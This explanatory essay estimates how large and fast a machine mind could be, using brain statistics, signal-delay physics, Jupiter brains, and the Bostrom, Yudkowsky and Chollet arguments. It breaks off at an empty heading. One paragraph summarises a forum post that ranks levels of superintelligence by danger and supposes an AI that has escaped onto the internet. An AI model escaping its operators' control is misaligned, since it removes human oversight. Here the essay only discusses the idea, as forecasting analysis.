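# Brain-sized and planet-sized minds: how large and how fast a machine intelligence could be

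## What it means for a mind to be larger or faster than a brain

Writers disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) could be much larger or faster than a human brain, and by how much. Some think it could be enormously larger and faster, because a computer does not have to fit inside a skull and its signals can travel at close to the speed of light. Others argue that heat, signal delay and the energy needed to move data keep an efficient mind small, or that a very large machine would hold many minds instead of one.

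Both lines of thought go back at least to the 1990s. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, argued that an animal's size and composition fix the timescale on which it can act, whereas a being that exists as software can act as fast as its computer allows. Sandberg listed four physical factors that limit any computer: how densely its parts can be packed, how fast each part can change state, how long signals take to travel between parts, and how much energy the machine needs and must shed as heat. Packing the parts closer together shortens signal delays but makes the machine harder to cool.

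### Four senses of size

People who call a mind "large" may mean its physical extent, its number of components, its memory, or its throughput. Physical extent is the distance from one side of the system to the other. Components are its working parts, such as the neurons in a brain or the transistors in a computer. Memory is the amount of information the system can hold. Throughput is the total work it does per second, whether on one task or a million.

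These quantities do not rise and fall together. The African elephant's brain is about three times as large as a human's and has about three times as many neurons, 257 billion. But *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with a large role in movement, which leaves roughly 6 billion for everything else. Sandberg's later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* concludes that a planet-sized computer would have to use reversible computing (which avoids erasing information and so can give off very little heat) or else consist mostly of passive storage. If it were mostly storage, it would have a vast memory but little throughput for its size.

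Memory is the hardest of the four to measure in a brain, since nobody knows how to read out what a brain holds. One substitute is the storage needed to record its wiring. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) multiplied the estimated number of synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, by the number of bytes needed to describe each. With 86 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 14 bytes per synapse, a list of which neuron connects to which fills about 0.6 petabytes, or 600 trillion bytes. The calculation halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron because each synapse belongs to two neurons. Across Nowinski's 72 cases, the estimates range from 0.14 to about 95 petabytes, depending on the counts and the detail recorded. These figures are for the size of a wiring diagram, which may be far more or far less than what a person can remember.

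### Two senses of speed

"Fast" also has two meanings. It can mean serial speed, which is how quickly a system completes steps that must follow one another, or throughput, which people sometimes describe as size instead.

Suppose that one copy of an AI model takes a tenth of a second for each step of reasoning, and that a proof needs 10,000 steps, each of which builds on the one before. One copy finishes the proof in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A company that runs a thousand copies has a thousand times the throughput, so it can finish a thousand such proofs in 17 minutes, but it can't finish any of them sooner. Extra copies help only with parallel work, which splits into parts that can be done at the same time, such as checking a thousand unrelated files.

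Most real jobs mix serial and parallel work. If a fraction *s* of a job is serial and the rest divides evenly among *n* copies, Amdahl's law says the copies finish it 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) times as fast as one copy would. When a tenth of the job is serial, a thousand copies are 9.9 times as fast as one, and even a million copies cannot reach a factor of 10. A claim that a future AI would think "a thousand times faster than a person" therefore means little unless its author specifies whether each copy runs faster or many copies work in parallel.

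### Units

Latency is the time a signal takes to get from one part of a system to another. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link or memory can move per second. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a lorry carrying 10 petabytes of hard disks on a ten-hour drive has a bandwidth of nearly 280 gigabytes a second but a latency of ten hours. High latency slows a system whose parts often exchange short messages, while low bandwidth slows one whose parts exchange a lot of data.

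Computing work is usually measured in FLOPs, which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point, and computing speed in FLOPs per second (FLOP/s). Neurons do not do this kind of arithmetic, so any FLOP/s figure for a brain is a conversion that depends on assumptions. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, for instance, gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, which spans three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000.

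### Reference figures for the human brain

Most comparisons between brains and machines start from the same handful of numbers. Several of them are less certain than their frequent repetition suggests.

| Quantity | Adult human brain |
|---|---|
| Volume | about 1,350 cubic centimetres |
| Neurons | 61 to 99 billion (usual figure: 86 billion) |
| Synapses | about 10¹⁴, possibly as many as 10¹⁵ |
| Power | 15 to 25 watts |
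| Typical firing rate (cortex) | 0.1 to 1.4 spikes per second |
| Maximum firing rate (fastest cortical cells) | about 340 per second over half a second; 856 per second for an instant |
| Signal speed | 0.5 to 120 metres per second, depending on the fibre |

*Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* reports the volume as an average from a large sample of the general population, along with a mean weight of 1,375 grams. The power range comes from *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. Other published values are close to it, such as the 12 watts used in the 2023 paper *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*.

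*Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain to a study of only four male brains. With so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the male average runs from 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same counting method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a clear explanation for the gap. The uncertainty matters little for comparing brains with machines, because it is less than a factor of two and the claims at issue often span many orders of magnitude.

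Synapse counts vary more. Nowinski cites one textbook estimate of 10¹⁴ for the whole brain and another of 1.5 × 10¹⁴ for the neocortex alone (most of the brain's folded outer layer), which cannot both be right. Published values for synapses per neuron range from 1,000 to about 30,000. With 86 billion neurons, the total could be anywhere between 4 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁵. This uncertainty carries over to any estimate of the brain's computing rate that starts from a synapse count.

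Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and most neurons in the cortex fire rarely. Electrodes in living human cortex typically record 0.1 to 1.4 spikes per second from each neuron, according to *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain*, although some studies report 4 to 7. An estimate based on energy use is similarly low. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) started with the energy human cortex gets from glucose, subtracted what the tissue uses for upkeep, and divided the remainder by the energy needed for one spike, about 2.2 billion molecules of the cell fuel ATP. Across 19 billion cortical neurons, that allows 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. Even when Lennie set several inputs to extreme values that favour more firing, the rate rose only to 0.94. Recordings may also overstate the average, because electrodes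 find active neurons more easily than silent ones.

In *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016) measured maximum firing rates in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most of whom had epilepsy. They injected increasing currents into 92 fast-spiking neurons, a specialised inhibitory type, until the spikes began to fail. On average, a cell could sustain 338 spikes per second for half a second. In the fastest cell, the shortest gap between two spikes corresponded to a rate of 856 per second. These rates were reached under artificial stimulation. For neurons in monkeys performing a task, Lennie cites a top rate of about 100 per second, sustained only briefly. Authors can therefore choose values for the speed of "the brain's clock" that differ by more than three orders of magnitude, and the choice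 largely determines how slow the brain looks beside a computer.

Across the nervous system, nerve fibres sheathed in myelin, a fatty insulator, carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, while bare fibres carry them at 0.5 to 10, according to *Preclinical Evidence for the Role of Botulinum Neurotoxin A*. *Whole-Brain Propagation Delays in Multiple Sclerosis, a Combined Tractography-Magnetoencephalography Study* found speeds of about 3 to 60 metres per second for connections between regions of healthy human brains. It also found that delays did not grow with the length of the connection, because longer connections were faster. Faster myelinated fibres take up more room, since speed rises roughly in proportion to the fibre's diameter, a relation that *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* takes from classic work on nerves.

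### How long light takes to cross a machine

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres in a second. The width of a system therefore sets a minimum latency between its far sides. In the table below, the lengths for the chip and the data centre are round numbers for scale, and the brain's width is the diameter of a sphere with the same volume.

| System | Distance across | Time for light to cross |
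|---|---|---|
| Large computer chip | 3 centimetres | 0.1 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) |
| Human brain | 14 centimetres | 0.5 nanoseconds |
| Large data centre | 1 kilometre | 3.3 microseconds (millionths of a second) |
| Earth | 12,700 kilometres | 42 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) |
| Jupiter | 140,000 kilometres | 0.47 seconds |

Actual signals are slower than light. Sandberg's post assumes that signals on a microprocessor travel at a tenth of light speed, while a nerve signal moving at 3 to 60 metres per second takes between 2 and 47 milliseconds to travel 14 centimetres. Light could cross the Earth in about the time the slower nerve signals take to cross a head, which makes a planet-sized mind sound less absurd. However, electronic parts also run much faster than neurons. A processor that takes one nanosecond per step would complete about 42 million steps in the time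 a light signal took to arrive from the far side of the planet. As Sandberg noted in 1999, the faster a system processes, the longer its internal delays seem from the inside.

A mind's volume grows with the cube of its width. Jupiter is about nine orders of magnitude wider than a brain and about 27 orders of magnitude greater in volume. A designer who accepts a longer signal delay therefore gets disproportionately more space for components, though heat and gravity limit how much of it is usable.

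### The origin of the "Jupiter brain"

A computer of planetary size or larger that runs one or more minds is usually called a "Jupiter brain". The term caught on in the early 1990s on the Extropians mailing list, an email discussion group of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits. In a comment under *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg concedes that the name is a bit misleading. The machine need not be close to Jupiter's size or resemble a brain, and it might run either one huge mind or a society of minds.

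It is not quite certain who coined the term. When a reader asked in August 1999, Sandberg (1999), in *Re: Meme trace*, traced the idea to Keith Henson, who had talked of turning the mass of Jupiter into computers that would run copies of himself. Sandberg guessed that the novelist Olaf Stapledon was the first to imagine a planet-sized mind. Bradbury (1999), in a reply also titled *Re: Meme trace*, objected that Henson did not claim the idea and that the earliest use seemed to be on the private Extropians list, probably by Perry Metzger. Bradbury added that only someone with access to the list's files could settle the question. By December, Sandberg's paper had a footnote crediting Metzger as the likely source, and Bradbury (2004), in *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, gave the same attribution.

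By then Bradbury had proposed a different design, the "Matrioshka brain", named after Russian nesting dolls. It is a set of nested shells of computers around a star. In his July 1999 message *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, he dismissed the Jupiter brain as obsolete, arguing that a solid object of that size would melt if it tried to use all the power of a star and would waste most of its energy pumping coolant.

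### Why forecasters care

The room above the human level affects how far AI could go and how fast it could get there. Sandberg's 1999 paper gives one reason to expect limits to matter in practice. When parts of a civilisation compete for resources, each has an incentive to expand its information processing, and this growth continues until it reaches a limit of physics or technology, or until conditions change. On that view, the limits help predict where the growth would end.

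A short forum post on the risks of superintelligence, *Sizes of superintelligence*, argues that the word, which means AI far beyond human ability, covers very different things, and sorts them into levels. The lowest is a system somewhat above a human, followed by one the size of Google and one that does a century of humanity's work in a year. A Jupiter brain is two levels further up. Each level needs a minimum amount of code, memory and energy. According to the post, the first threats to human survival appear between the second and third levels, and an AI that had escaped onto the internet would probably fall short of that for lack of computing resources. The post gives no calculations to support these levels, but they show how a forecast of danger can depend on an unstated assumption about size. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* concludes that superintelligence is highly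 unlikely in the foreseeable future, because the computation would need far more energy than human civilisation can supply.

The kind of speed also matters to forecasts. If future systems gain mainly in throughput, they could pursue a great many research projects at once, but a project made of long chains of dependent steps would finish only a little sooner. A large gain in serial speed would also reduce the time those chains take, at least where no step has to wait for a person or a laboratory experiment.

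The evidence comes from comparisons with the brain, calculations from physics, estimates of energy use, the anatomy of animal brains, measurements of working computers, experiments with larger models and larger teams of AI agents, and theories of what makes a system one mind.

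## Arguments that compare the brain with a computer or a bigger brain

Many claims about enormous machine minds start from a list of the ways computer hardware outperforms nerve tissue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up the best-known list in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

### Bostrom's hardware advantages

Bostrom first compares the speeds of neurons and processors. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 gigahertz), ten million times as fast. At the speed of neurons, anything a brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred steps in a row. The brain makes up for this by doing a huge amount of work in parallel, but many useful algorithms are hard to divide into parallel parts.

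Computers can also send signals faster than brains. Axons, the fibres that carry neurons' spikes, transmit them at 120 metres per second or less, whereas processors can exchange optical signals at the speed of light. A computer has room for more parts, too. A human brain has to fit in a skull and run on the energy the body can supply, but a supercomputer can fill a warehouse and use other machines connected by cable. Bostrom adds that people can hold only four or five items in mind at once, that neurons are less reliable than transistors, and that brains tire after a few hours of work.

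A digital mind would also have advantages that come from being software. Programmers could edit or copy it, and the copies could share a goal and exchange files to pool what each had learned. A single advantage, if large enough, would support Bostrom's conclusion even if he were wrong about others on the list.

The processor's lead over neurons depends on which firing rate is used. Bostrom explains in his notes that 200 spikes per second is a peak, which some neurons reach in short bursts, and that a few unusual cells may reach 750. The lead falls to about 2 million times with the fastest rate that Wang and colleagues recorded in human tissue, 856 per second, and rises to 20 billion times with the lowest typical rate in living cortex, 0.1 per second.

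The figure for long-term memory is even less certain. Bostrom cites an estimate of one billion bits, or 125 megabytes, from experiments on how quickly people learn and forget. Nowinski's bare list of the brain's connections takes up about five million times as much space, though it records the wiring and not what a person remembers.

By the book's figures, the brain uses far less power than a supercomputer. China's Tianhe-2, the fastest computer when the book was written, drew 17.6 megawatts, nearly a million times the brain's 20 watts.

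### The size that signal delay allows

Bostrom calculates how large a system can be if a signal must be able to travel between any two of its parts and back within 10 milliseconds. The limit is 0.11 cubic metres for a biological brain and 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet, for an electronic system.

The book gives these results without the working, but they match a simple formula. If the round trip may take a time *T* and signals travel at speed *v*, the two farthest points can be *vT*/2 apart. A sphere of that diameter has the volume

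*V* = (π/6)(*vT*/2)³.

A nerve signal travelling at 120 metres per second covers 60 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, and a sphere of that diameter holds 0.11 cubic metres. Bostrom assumes that electronic signals travel at 70% of light speed, which gives a diameter of 1,050 kilometres, slightly more than that of the dwarf planet Ceres. This diameter is 1.75 million times as large, and volume grows with the cube of diameter, so the electronic sphere has more than 10¹⁸ times the volume. At full light speed, its volume would be 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres.

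The arithmetic is right, but the 10-millisecond deadline is harder to justify. A volume of 0.11 cubic metres is about 80 times that of a human brain, so the deadline cannot explain why human brains are no larger. Bostrom also used the speed of the fastest nerve fibres in the body. Connections between regions of the human brain carry signals at about 3 to 60 metres per second, and a signal would need to travel at 28 metres per second to cross a 14-centimetre brain and return in time. People can think even though many of the brain's long connections would miss the deadline and, according to Bostrom's notes, delays within the central nervous system can reach 100 milliseconds.

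A more serious difficulty is that both systems have the same deadline, although one has much faster parts. The delay ratio takes this difference into account by dividing the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time one local processing step takes. A signal crosses the 60-centimetre brain in 5 milliseconds, and a neuron firing 200 times a second also takes 5 milliseconds per step, so the delay ratio is 1. A signal crosses the dwarf planet in 5 milliseconds too, but a 2-gigahertz processor completes ten million steps in that time, so the delay ratio is ten million.

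The same formula applies to an electronic system that must keep a delay ratio of 1, with signals travelling at 70% of light speed.

| Speed of each step, relative to a neuron at 200 per second | Greatest width | Volume, relative to a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 1,050 kilometres | 4.5 × 10²⁰ times |
| 1,000 times as fast | 1.05 kilometres | 4.5 × 10¹¹ times |
| 10,000 times as fast | 105 metres | 450 million times |
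| 1 million times as fast | 1.05 metres | 450 times |
| 10 million times as fast | 10.5 centimetres | 0.45 times |

At full processor speed, the machine is less than half the size of a human brain, because electronic components switch ten million times faster than neurons but send signals only 1.75 million times faster. If distant parts must exchange signals at every step, the machine can therefore be planet-sized or run ten million times faster than a brain, but not both.

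A machine need not work that way. If its parts can do a lot of work between exchanges of signals, it can be much larger than the limits in the table. The brain comparison can't show how much larger, because that depends on the machine's architecture. Bostrom recognises the trade-off elsewhere in the book. To a mind running a million times faster than a person's, a message across the globe would seem to take about as long as a jet flight does now, so he expects very fast minds that need to talk often to move into the same building.

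### Speed, numbers and quality

One of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence is speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but several orders of magnitude faster. His example is an emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

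In 2014, Bostrom defined a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any present system in many general fields. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) had used a stricter definition, which excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, since nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". To illustrate the 2014 definition, Bostrom imagines "MegaEarth", a planet with a million times as many people as ours. If one person in 10 billion is a genius of Newton's rank, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once.

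It is doubtful that they would achieve 700,000 times as much. In a discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on this chapter of the book, Phil Goetz reported comparing four lists of major scientific and technical advances with the number of scientists at work. By his count, major advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He thought this happened because a large scientific community can't absorb what its members produce. Others in the discussion thought it more likely that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. The figures fit both explanations, and under either one a collective's output grows far more slowly than its membership.

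The third form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom admits that the idea is murky. He says such a mind would exceed ours by at least as much as ours exceeds an elephant's, a dolphin's or a chimpanzee's. He also points to people who cannot recognise a simple tune but are normal in most other respects. Their condition suggests that some talents need specialised circuits as well as general processing power, and there may be useful circuits that no human has.

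These examples support the claim that better minds than ours are possible, but they are weak evidence that size would produce them. Elephants and whales have larger brains than people, and probably more raw computing power, as Bostrom says. He attributes humans' intellectual advantage largely to features of brain architecture.

The first form corresponds to serial speed and the second to throughput, so Bostrom expects the first to suit serial work and the second parallel work. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a fast enough single mind could do at least as well as a comparable group on nearly anything, because it need not split up the task and loses less to communication. The post gives one possible exception, that a group brings together people with different knowledge and approaches, but adds that one fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

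### From fast parts to a fast mind

A transistor is a switch, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses, and the result depends partly on when they arrive. To estimate how fast a machine could think from the speed of its transistors, a writer has to assume how much computing it takes to replace one neuron.

In 1998, Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and estimated that the whole brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second. He contrasted this with the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴. Moravec had compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges in images, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. Replacing Bostrom's 100 signals per second with the 0.1 to 1.4 that electrodes typically record in human cortex lowers his estimate to between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 3.5 × 10¹⁵, which is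 closer to Moravec's.

Even an exact figure for the brain's computing power would not tell us how to program a computer to think like a person. In 2013, Tianhe-2 ran at 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, over 300 times Moravec's estimate for the brain, but nobody had a program that could make it think like a person.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, try to get around the uncertainty with a generous allowance. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement, explains their argument more fully. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons, they write, fire only about a hundred times. Even if it takes 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one spike, a machine that switches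 a billion times a second could do the work of a million spikes in a row each second, and so think 10,000 times faster than a human.

Yudkowsky and Soares's thousand operations are sequential steps, not the number of transistors needed to simulate a neuron. They assume that hundreds of transistors represent the state of one neuron and that these change a thousand times in sequence for every spike. They leave out the computation that decides whether the neuron fires. They know of no agreed figure for it, but would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand more sequential steps.

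Counting only steps in series makes sense if a machine can do many operations at once. Adding up 10,000 inputs takes 9,999 additions, but a machine can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, and finish in 14 rounds. If every addition in a round has its own circuit, a thousand steps is ample for that part of a neuron's work. But most computers have far fewer arithmetic circuits than a brain has synapses, so they must process in turn synapses that work in parallel in the brain, and must fetch each connection strength from memory before using it.

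Running a brain 10,000 times faster also takes 10,000 times the throughput. Using Bostrom's range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, that is 10¹⁸ to 10²¹, or roughly 30 to 30,000 copies of Tianhe-2. Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote a book about a future economy of brain emulations, takes a similar view in his chapter *Scales*. He expects the cost of running an emulation to rise nearly in proportion to its speed over a wide range of speeds, because brains are so parallel. The upper end of that range of speeds depends on how fast the simulated neurons can send signals and how quickly they can compute which signals to send.

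Speeding up only the axons or only the synapses has a limited effect. In a 1997 email about speeding up biological brains, Sandberg pointed out that even with much faster axons, the brain would still be slowed by its synapses, which take milliseconds to pass a signal on. If a step took 4 milliseconds in the axon and 1 in the synapse, an axon that worked instantly would make the step only five times as fast.

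The same thing happens in a whole project. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky guesses that processors a thousand times as fast would speed up AI research by a factor of five at most, and that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might speed it up by a factor of 50. By Amdahl's law, these guesses imply that 20% of the work in the first case, and 2% in the second, would go no faster than before.

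The comparison still supports a claim about hardware that someone could build. If engineers gave a human-like mind enough purpose-made circuits, it could think thousands of times faster than a person because transistors switch so quickly. The speed of today's AI models has to be measured, since they run on shared chips and do not imitate neurons one by one.

### What a larger brain might do

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram asks what a brain could do if it kept the general design of a human brain but had 100 trillion neurons, about a thousand times as many. He reasons mainly from the behaviour of artificial neural networks, which have gained new abilities as they have grown.

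Wolfram first suggests that a bigger brain would have more concepts. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, while artificial networks can already contain millions of internal patterns that act somewhat like concepts and mostly have no name. A mind with millions of words could communicate faster, because it could say in one word what now takes a phrase. But it would need longer to learn the language and would find it harder to express slight variations of meaning, as happens with technical jargon.

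It would probably also have more working memory, the small store of items a mind can use and change while it thinks. That would let it follow more deeply nested sentences and reasoning. Wolfram expects it to cope better with abstractions built on other abstractions and to notice analogies between fields that no single person has time to learn. It might also control more moving parts at once. People can fly helicopters, but they could not fly quadcopters until digital controllers took over most of the work.

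Wolfram argues that computational irreducibility limits what a bigger brain could do. For some processes, the only general way to find out what will happen is to run them step by step. Even these processes have regularities, which he calls pockets of reducibility, that let a mind predict some outcomes without running every step. The laws of motion, for instance, let a person predict where a ball will land without following its atoms. A bigger brain could hold more of these shortcuts in mind, but for a problem with no shortcut, the only way to get the answer sooner is to run the steps faster.

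A larger brain might even be slower. Wolfram notes that animals with smaller brains generally seem to react more quickly, and he expects a brain that must process more data before each decision to decide more slowly. He also assumes that a brain with more neurons but the same design would still produce a single stream of thought.

The essay is informed speculation and contains no experiment. Wolfram asks whether vocabulary is linked to brain size but does not answer the question. The 30,000 words might reflect what people need to talk about rather than what their brains can hold.

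Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks Bostrom's book has this kind of gap too. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of the book, he accuses Bostrom of treating intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit. Davis writes that brain size, memory and processing speed are quantities of that sort, but that nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. He says there is no useful measure of intelligence across animals, and that differences in these quantities do not seem to explain much of the difference in intelligence between people. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare with humans as humans compare with mice. Davis asks what would follow if it compared with humans more as an elephant compares with a mouse, since the elephant's much larger brain brings no comparable gain in power.

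Rob Bensinger answered for MIRI in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015). Bostrom's equations treat intelligence as one number, but he calls this a simplification and says that a profile of many separate abilities would serve as well. Bensinger thinks the argument is more plausible without the word "intelligence". If an AI's skill at programming helps it build a better programmer, that one ability is enough to start the process, and the question is then whether its other abilities keep up. The hardware differences Bostrom lists are orders of magnitude larger than those between any two mammals, so comparing elephants with mice gives no special reason to expect a small gap.

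That reply removes an objection but does not show that greater size produces greater ability. If mammals are a poor guide to a machine with a million times the hardware, they are weak evidence both for and against that claim. Davis is right that no one has a rule for converting size into ability.

Davis argues separately that "all that running faster does is to save you time". If one machine is ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do everything the faster one can, but it takes ten times as long. Bensinger replies that saving time is the danger. Scientists who thought a million times faster than humans would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day.

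Bensinger's argument is stronger here. Davis is correct about what the slower machine could eventually compute, but we can't use that to judge which would finish first, since a person with a pencil and unlimited paper could also eventually carry out any computer program. Bensinger does make the large concession that if a discovery requires a new particle accelerator, the time it takes to build one may matter more than the speed of thought.

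### Intelligence that depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the AI software library Keras, would extend that concession to almost everything. His 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* argues that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment and a culture. Speeding up or enlarging only the brain would therefore achieve little, just as a faster conveyor belt does not raise a factory's output if the other machines stay the same. Yudkowsky's reply quotes and answers the essay passage by passage.

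Chollet concludes from several kinds of evidence that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only intelligence that suits particular problems. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, because it comes prepared for hands and a movable head. People with exceptionally high IQs do not gain proportionate power over the world. The "no free lunch" theorem in mathematics shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems.

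Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it matters here, because the real world is not a random selection from all possible worlds. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After four heads and no tails, for example, it gives tails a probability of one in six. The rule gives no advantage if the coin is fair, but it adapts to any constant bias and is therefore more general than a rule that always predicts 73% heads. Humans can spot patterns that Laplace's rule misses, such as strict alternation between heads and tails. Similarly, humans can work on the Moon, unlike octopuses, although evolution prepared neither for it.

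Yudkowsky responds to the evidence from gifted people by arguing that human brains all share one design and differ only slightly. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, so his career tells us little about a mind that large or that fast. Yudkowsky also asks why Chollet's reasoning wouldn't rule out humans greatly outdoing chimpanzees, who also depend on their surroundings.

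On culture, he points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days, without studying any human games, it surpassed what people had learned about Go over centuries. He grants that a mind needs some experience of the world, but nothing in Chollet's argument shows that it needs a lot or that gathering it must take decades.

AlphaGo Zero is good evidence against the idea that a mind must inherit a culture to surpass it. But Go is unusually well suited to learning without one, because a computer can simulate a whole game and determine with certainty who won. The program could therefore gain experience as fast as its hardware allowed. A mind could not learn whether a drug is safe in old age this way without a very good simulation of the human body.

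Chollet also seems right that much of what people can do depends on things outside their heads. In *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems using things such as technology. They note that human intelligence has not changed much, so most of the growth in human power must have another source. An AI could use the same tools, and Yudkowsky expects it to use them better because it could connect to them directly instead of through eyes and fingers.

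He also cites a chess game in which the world champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together online. He thinks it shows how poorly human brains combine when speech is their only link. A single game is weak evidence, but it does suggest that the number of brains in a system matters less than the connections between them.

### Limits that belong to biology

Comparisons with the brain are strongest when they explain why a human limit exists and why a machine would not share it. For example, thinner axons would save space and energy, so more neurons could fit into the same skull, but Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons already seem to be nearly as thin as they can be. An axon passes a spike along by opening tiny channels in its membrane, and these sometimes open by accident. According to Bostrom's notes, these accidental openings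 would set off false signals in an axon thinner than about 0.1 micrometres. Metal wires and optical fibres have no such channels. A computer also does not have to be small enough to fit through a birth canal, and its owners can supply far more power than a human body could.

These arguments make it very likely that the human brain is not the largest or fastest mind that could exist. They don't show how much larger or faster a machine could be, because a machine without the brain's biological limits still has limits of its own. Its wires also have to shed heat, and because signals can't travel faster than light, they take longer to cross a larger computer. Dividing a processor's speed by a neuron's ignores both limits.

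## Calculations from physics: delay, heat and mass

Delay, heat, gravity and the space wiring takes up all limit how large a machine can be. Sandberg calculated most of these limits in 1999 and returned to delay and heat in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* The algebra is simple, but the answers depend heavily on the assumed materials and design.

### The delay ratio

Sandberg's 1999 formula for the delay ratio is

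*S* = *L*/(*vt*),

where *L* is the length of the system, *v* the speed of its signals and *t* the time its parts take for one processing step, or cycle.

For the human brain, Sandberg used a length of 10 centimetres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a cycle of one millisecond, which gives a ratio of 1. For a 1999 microprocessor he gave a ratio of 0.01 to 0.001, without stating his inputs. A chip one centimetre across with a one-nanosecond cycle has a ratio of 0.03 if its signals move at light speed, and 0.3 if they move at a tenth of it, as he assumed in the later post. By any of these figures, signals took only a fraction of a cycle to cross the 1999 chip.

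His figure for the internet, about 3, is harder to accept. He assumed a length of 1,000 kilometres and signals near light speed, so a crossing takes 3.3 milliseconds. The ratio is 3 only if one cycle lasts about a millisecond, as in his brain example. With a processor's one-nanosecond cycle, the ratio is 3.3 million. The internet is also much wider than 1,000 kilometres, and a delay of 200 milliseconds between continents would raise the ratio to 200 million.

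The brain's value is also uncertain. A one-millisecond cycle is close to the fastest firing recorded in human cortex. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* uses a top rate of 100 spikes per second and delays of a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds, which give ratios from 0.1 to 10. A typical cortical neuron fires about once a second, and Sandberg's original calculation gives 0.001 if that interval is used as the cycle.

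### A planet that keeps in step

If every part of a machine must receive a signal from every other part before taking its next step, signals must be able to cross the whole machine within one cycle time *t*. A signal at light speed *c* takes 2*R*/*c* to cross a sphere of radius *R*, so the radius can be at most *tc*/2, or *tc*/4 if a part must send a request and wait for the answer.

With a one-nanosecond cycle, the radius can be at most 15 centimetres. With a cycle of one femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond, the limit is 0.15 micrometres, smaller than a bacterium. For a planet with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, the cycle must last at least 0.04 seconds, so the whole planet can complete at most 25 cycles a second.

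A planet-sized mind would be slow for a computer, but much closer to the speed of a brain. By Bostrom's estimate, a human brain performs little more than a hundred sequential steps per second, and the planet would need four seconds for a hundred. Each of the planet's steps could include far more computation, however, because its processors would keep working between exchanges.

Sandberg reached a similar result in 1999 by a different method. A human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so a humanlike mind running at normal speed could spread over about 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it. Light covers that distance, more than twice the width of the Earth, in a tenth of a second. A larger machine could still work if some of its parts could work without waiting for data from the others, for instance if fast local groups exchanged results less often.

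The same reasoning favours small components. A component cannot switch faster than a signal can cross it. If its width is halved, eight times as many fit into the same space and each can run twice as fast, so the maximum computing in that space rises 16-fold.

### The case against planet-sized minds

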